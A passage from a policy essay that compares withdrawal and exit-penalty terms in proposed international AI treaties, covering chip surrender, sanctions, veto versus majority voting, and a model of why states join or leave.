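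| WAICO | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting; two-thirds of members must be present | No change, as the United States is not a member |

The 15-member council would be hard to boycott, because six members would have to stay away to prevent a meeting. The MIRI draft is the most fragile of the four. Its rule that both countries' inspectors must approve large training runs would stop working as written if either country left. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add other powerful states as needed, so this weakness may last only for the early years.

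Forethought's rule looks like an oversight, since the draft treaty has no withdrawal clause and no provision for the American share if the United States left. If the others cancelled that share, they would hold the remaining 48% of ownership, although companies' shares carry no votes.

Offering benefits that members lose if they leave is a gentler way to discourage exits. Under Forethought's plan, members could buy frontier chips and receive a share of the profits. Non-members that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, some of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan would shut all others out of AI-related trade.

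This would give most countries a strong reason to stay, but it would work least well on the United States, which would supply much of what the others wanted. If the United States left, the remaining members could withhold some chips and equipment, but it could withhold models and computing power from them. The threat would be more serious for China, which has a tenth of the world's compute, though years of export controls have already led China to prepare for it.

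### Would a departing state give up its chips?

Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* has the harshest exit terms. A state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, the same test as in nuclear treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the agency certify that the state will be unable to develop or use dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes putting its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the agency's control or making them permanently inoperable.

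Under Article XII, members may still take "Protective Actions" against a state that has left the treaty if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. In the similar MIRI draft, such actions range from trade and visa restrictions to targeted cyber or military attacks, with force allowed only in an emergency or after other means have failed.

For the United States, compliance would mean giving up most of its AI hardware. It has about 12 million H100-equivalents, 72% of a total of about 17 million. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at that price the US share would cost well over $300 billion. Companies across the economy would also lose the AI services that run on these chips.

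A great power that wanted to leave seems very unlikely to agree to this. It would need the chips if it was leaving to build more powerful AI, and it would want them even more if it was leaving because an outsider was close to building superintelligence. Article XV treats the departing state as the threat, but the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving could just as easily be a threat to that state.

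A government could also avoid the clause by never giving notice, and harsher terms for lawful exit make it more tempting to stay in name and stop complying. Russia stopped New START inspections while it was still a party. North Korea did give notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed the decision. It left in 2003, and many states still do not recognize its withdrawal, but by then their legal position made little difference to its weapons program.

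The clause could still be useful. If the treaty had been working, inspectors would already have a list of the state's large clusters, so a refusal to hand them over would be obvious at once. The other members would then know that the state meant to keep its ability to build dangerous AI, and they would have a clear legal reason for sanctions. Smaller states might well comply, since the major powers could credibly threaten them.

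Military action against the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so other governments would probably stop at sanctions. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members can shut down each other's chips.

### Whether exit penalties would keep states out

The obvious objection to Article XV is that a government that can foresee such terms will not join. There is good evidence that states want to be able to leave. Congress agreed to join the WHO in 1948 only with a right to withdraw, and governments have written exit clauses into many organizations' treaties since then. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found exit clauses in 41% of organizations where every member has a veto, 57% of those that decide by majority with equal votes, and 77% of those with weighted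 votes. States seem to insist on an exit clause more often when others can outvote them.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans explain this pattern with a simple model in *Insuring the weak*. Suppose a state that the other members can outvote gains 10 from belonging to an agency, and would forfeit that gain and lose another 6 if it left without permission. Once it has joined, the majority could impose policies that reduce its gains by up to 16 before it preferred to leave. It would then be 6 worse off than if it had never joined, so a state that expects this stays out.

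| Protection for the outvoted member | Most the majority can take | Member's final position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None; leaving costs 6 | 16 | −6 |
| None; leaving costs 20 | 30 | −20 |
| Free exit | 10 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 10 |

A higher penalty lets the majority demand more, which makes joining less attractive. The model's one exception is a state that would gain a lot by leaving while the others kept to the rules, because the majority has to treat it well to keep it. If the state would gain 8 by leaving and face a penalty of 6, the majority must keep it at least 2 ahead, so it will join without any protection. Limits on frontier AI could create such a gain, because a state that left could race ahead while the others held back. But Article XV is meant to make the penalty larger than the gain, and with a penalty of 20, the same state could end up 12 behind.

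According to the model, severe penalties for leaving would deter the United States and China most from joining the 15-member agency, where each has one vote. They should matter less in the MIRI draft, where both have a veto. This suggests a trade-off between a veto, which makes joining safer, and majority voting, which lets the agency keep working after an exit. Even a state with a veto might want an easier way out, because a veto wouldn't protect it from changes outside the agency, such as a rival that never joined.

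One reply is that staying out would not be safe either, because the "Protective Actions" could also apply to states that had never joined. Once the United States and China were members, a smaller country would gain little protection by refusing to join. This argument does not help to persuade the two powers, because no coalition without them would be strong enough to threaten anyone.

Exits may also not need such strong deterrents. Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses do not make withdrawals more likely, although their working paper warned that they might in the long run. They suggest special penalties for powerful members, together with privileges such as extra veto rights to keep them in. Members would have to choose a penalty that a great power might actually comply with, perhaps several years' dues or a requirement to admit inspectors for a year after leaving. States sometimes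 accept obligations that outlast their membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

Members could also omit the exit clause. Finke would do so if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The treaty is an odd example, because it let any party end it with two years' notice, and Japan did. The WHO, which has no exit clause, is a better example. The lack of a clause has made it easier for states to return, but it did not stop the United States or Argentina from leaving.

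### Combining the two designs

Governments can centralize some functions and leave others to separate bodies. Chip tracking and inspections depend on each other, since inspectors need to know where the chips are, so there is a good case for putting them in one agency. Scientific assessment, technical standards and an incident hotline could stay outside it, with their own members, budgets and notice periods. Cihon and his coauthors also liked the idea of a central body made of separable modules.

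The hotline is probably the easiest part to start with. MIRI's path to a treaty includes secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials well before any binding limits. The channel agreed in September 2026 could become one of these. It would be worth keeping it legally separate from any later treaty so that it survives if the treaty fails.

A serious argument against splitting the work is that a state might stay in a single agency if escaping inspection also meant giving up its vote on standards and its access to shared research. A mixed design makes it easier to quit the inspectorate, where both powers' participation matters most. The Bush administration's Asia Pacific Partnership gave the United States a similar way to reject Kyoto without looking isolated.

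The strength of this argument depends on what the bundle is worth. A vote on file formats would hardly persuade a government to give up a decisive lead in AI, but a share of the profits from jointly built models, as in Forethought's plan, might persuade a country that could not build such models itself. For the United States and perhaps China, membership would probably have to offer something only the other could give, above all confidence that the other was observing the same limits. A central agency or a separate inspectorate can offer that confidence only while both countries belong to it.
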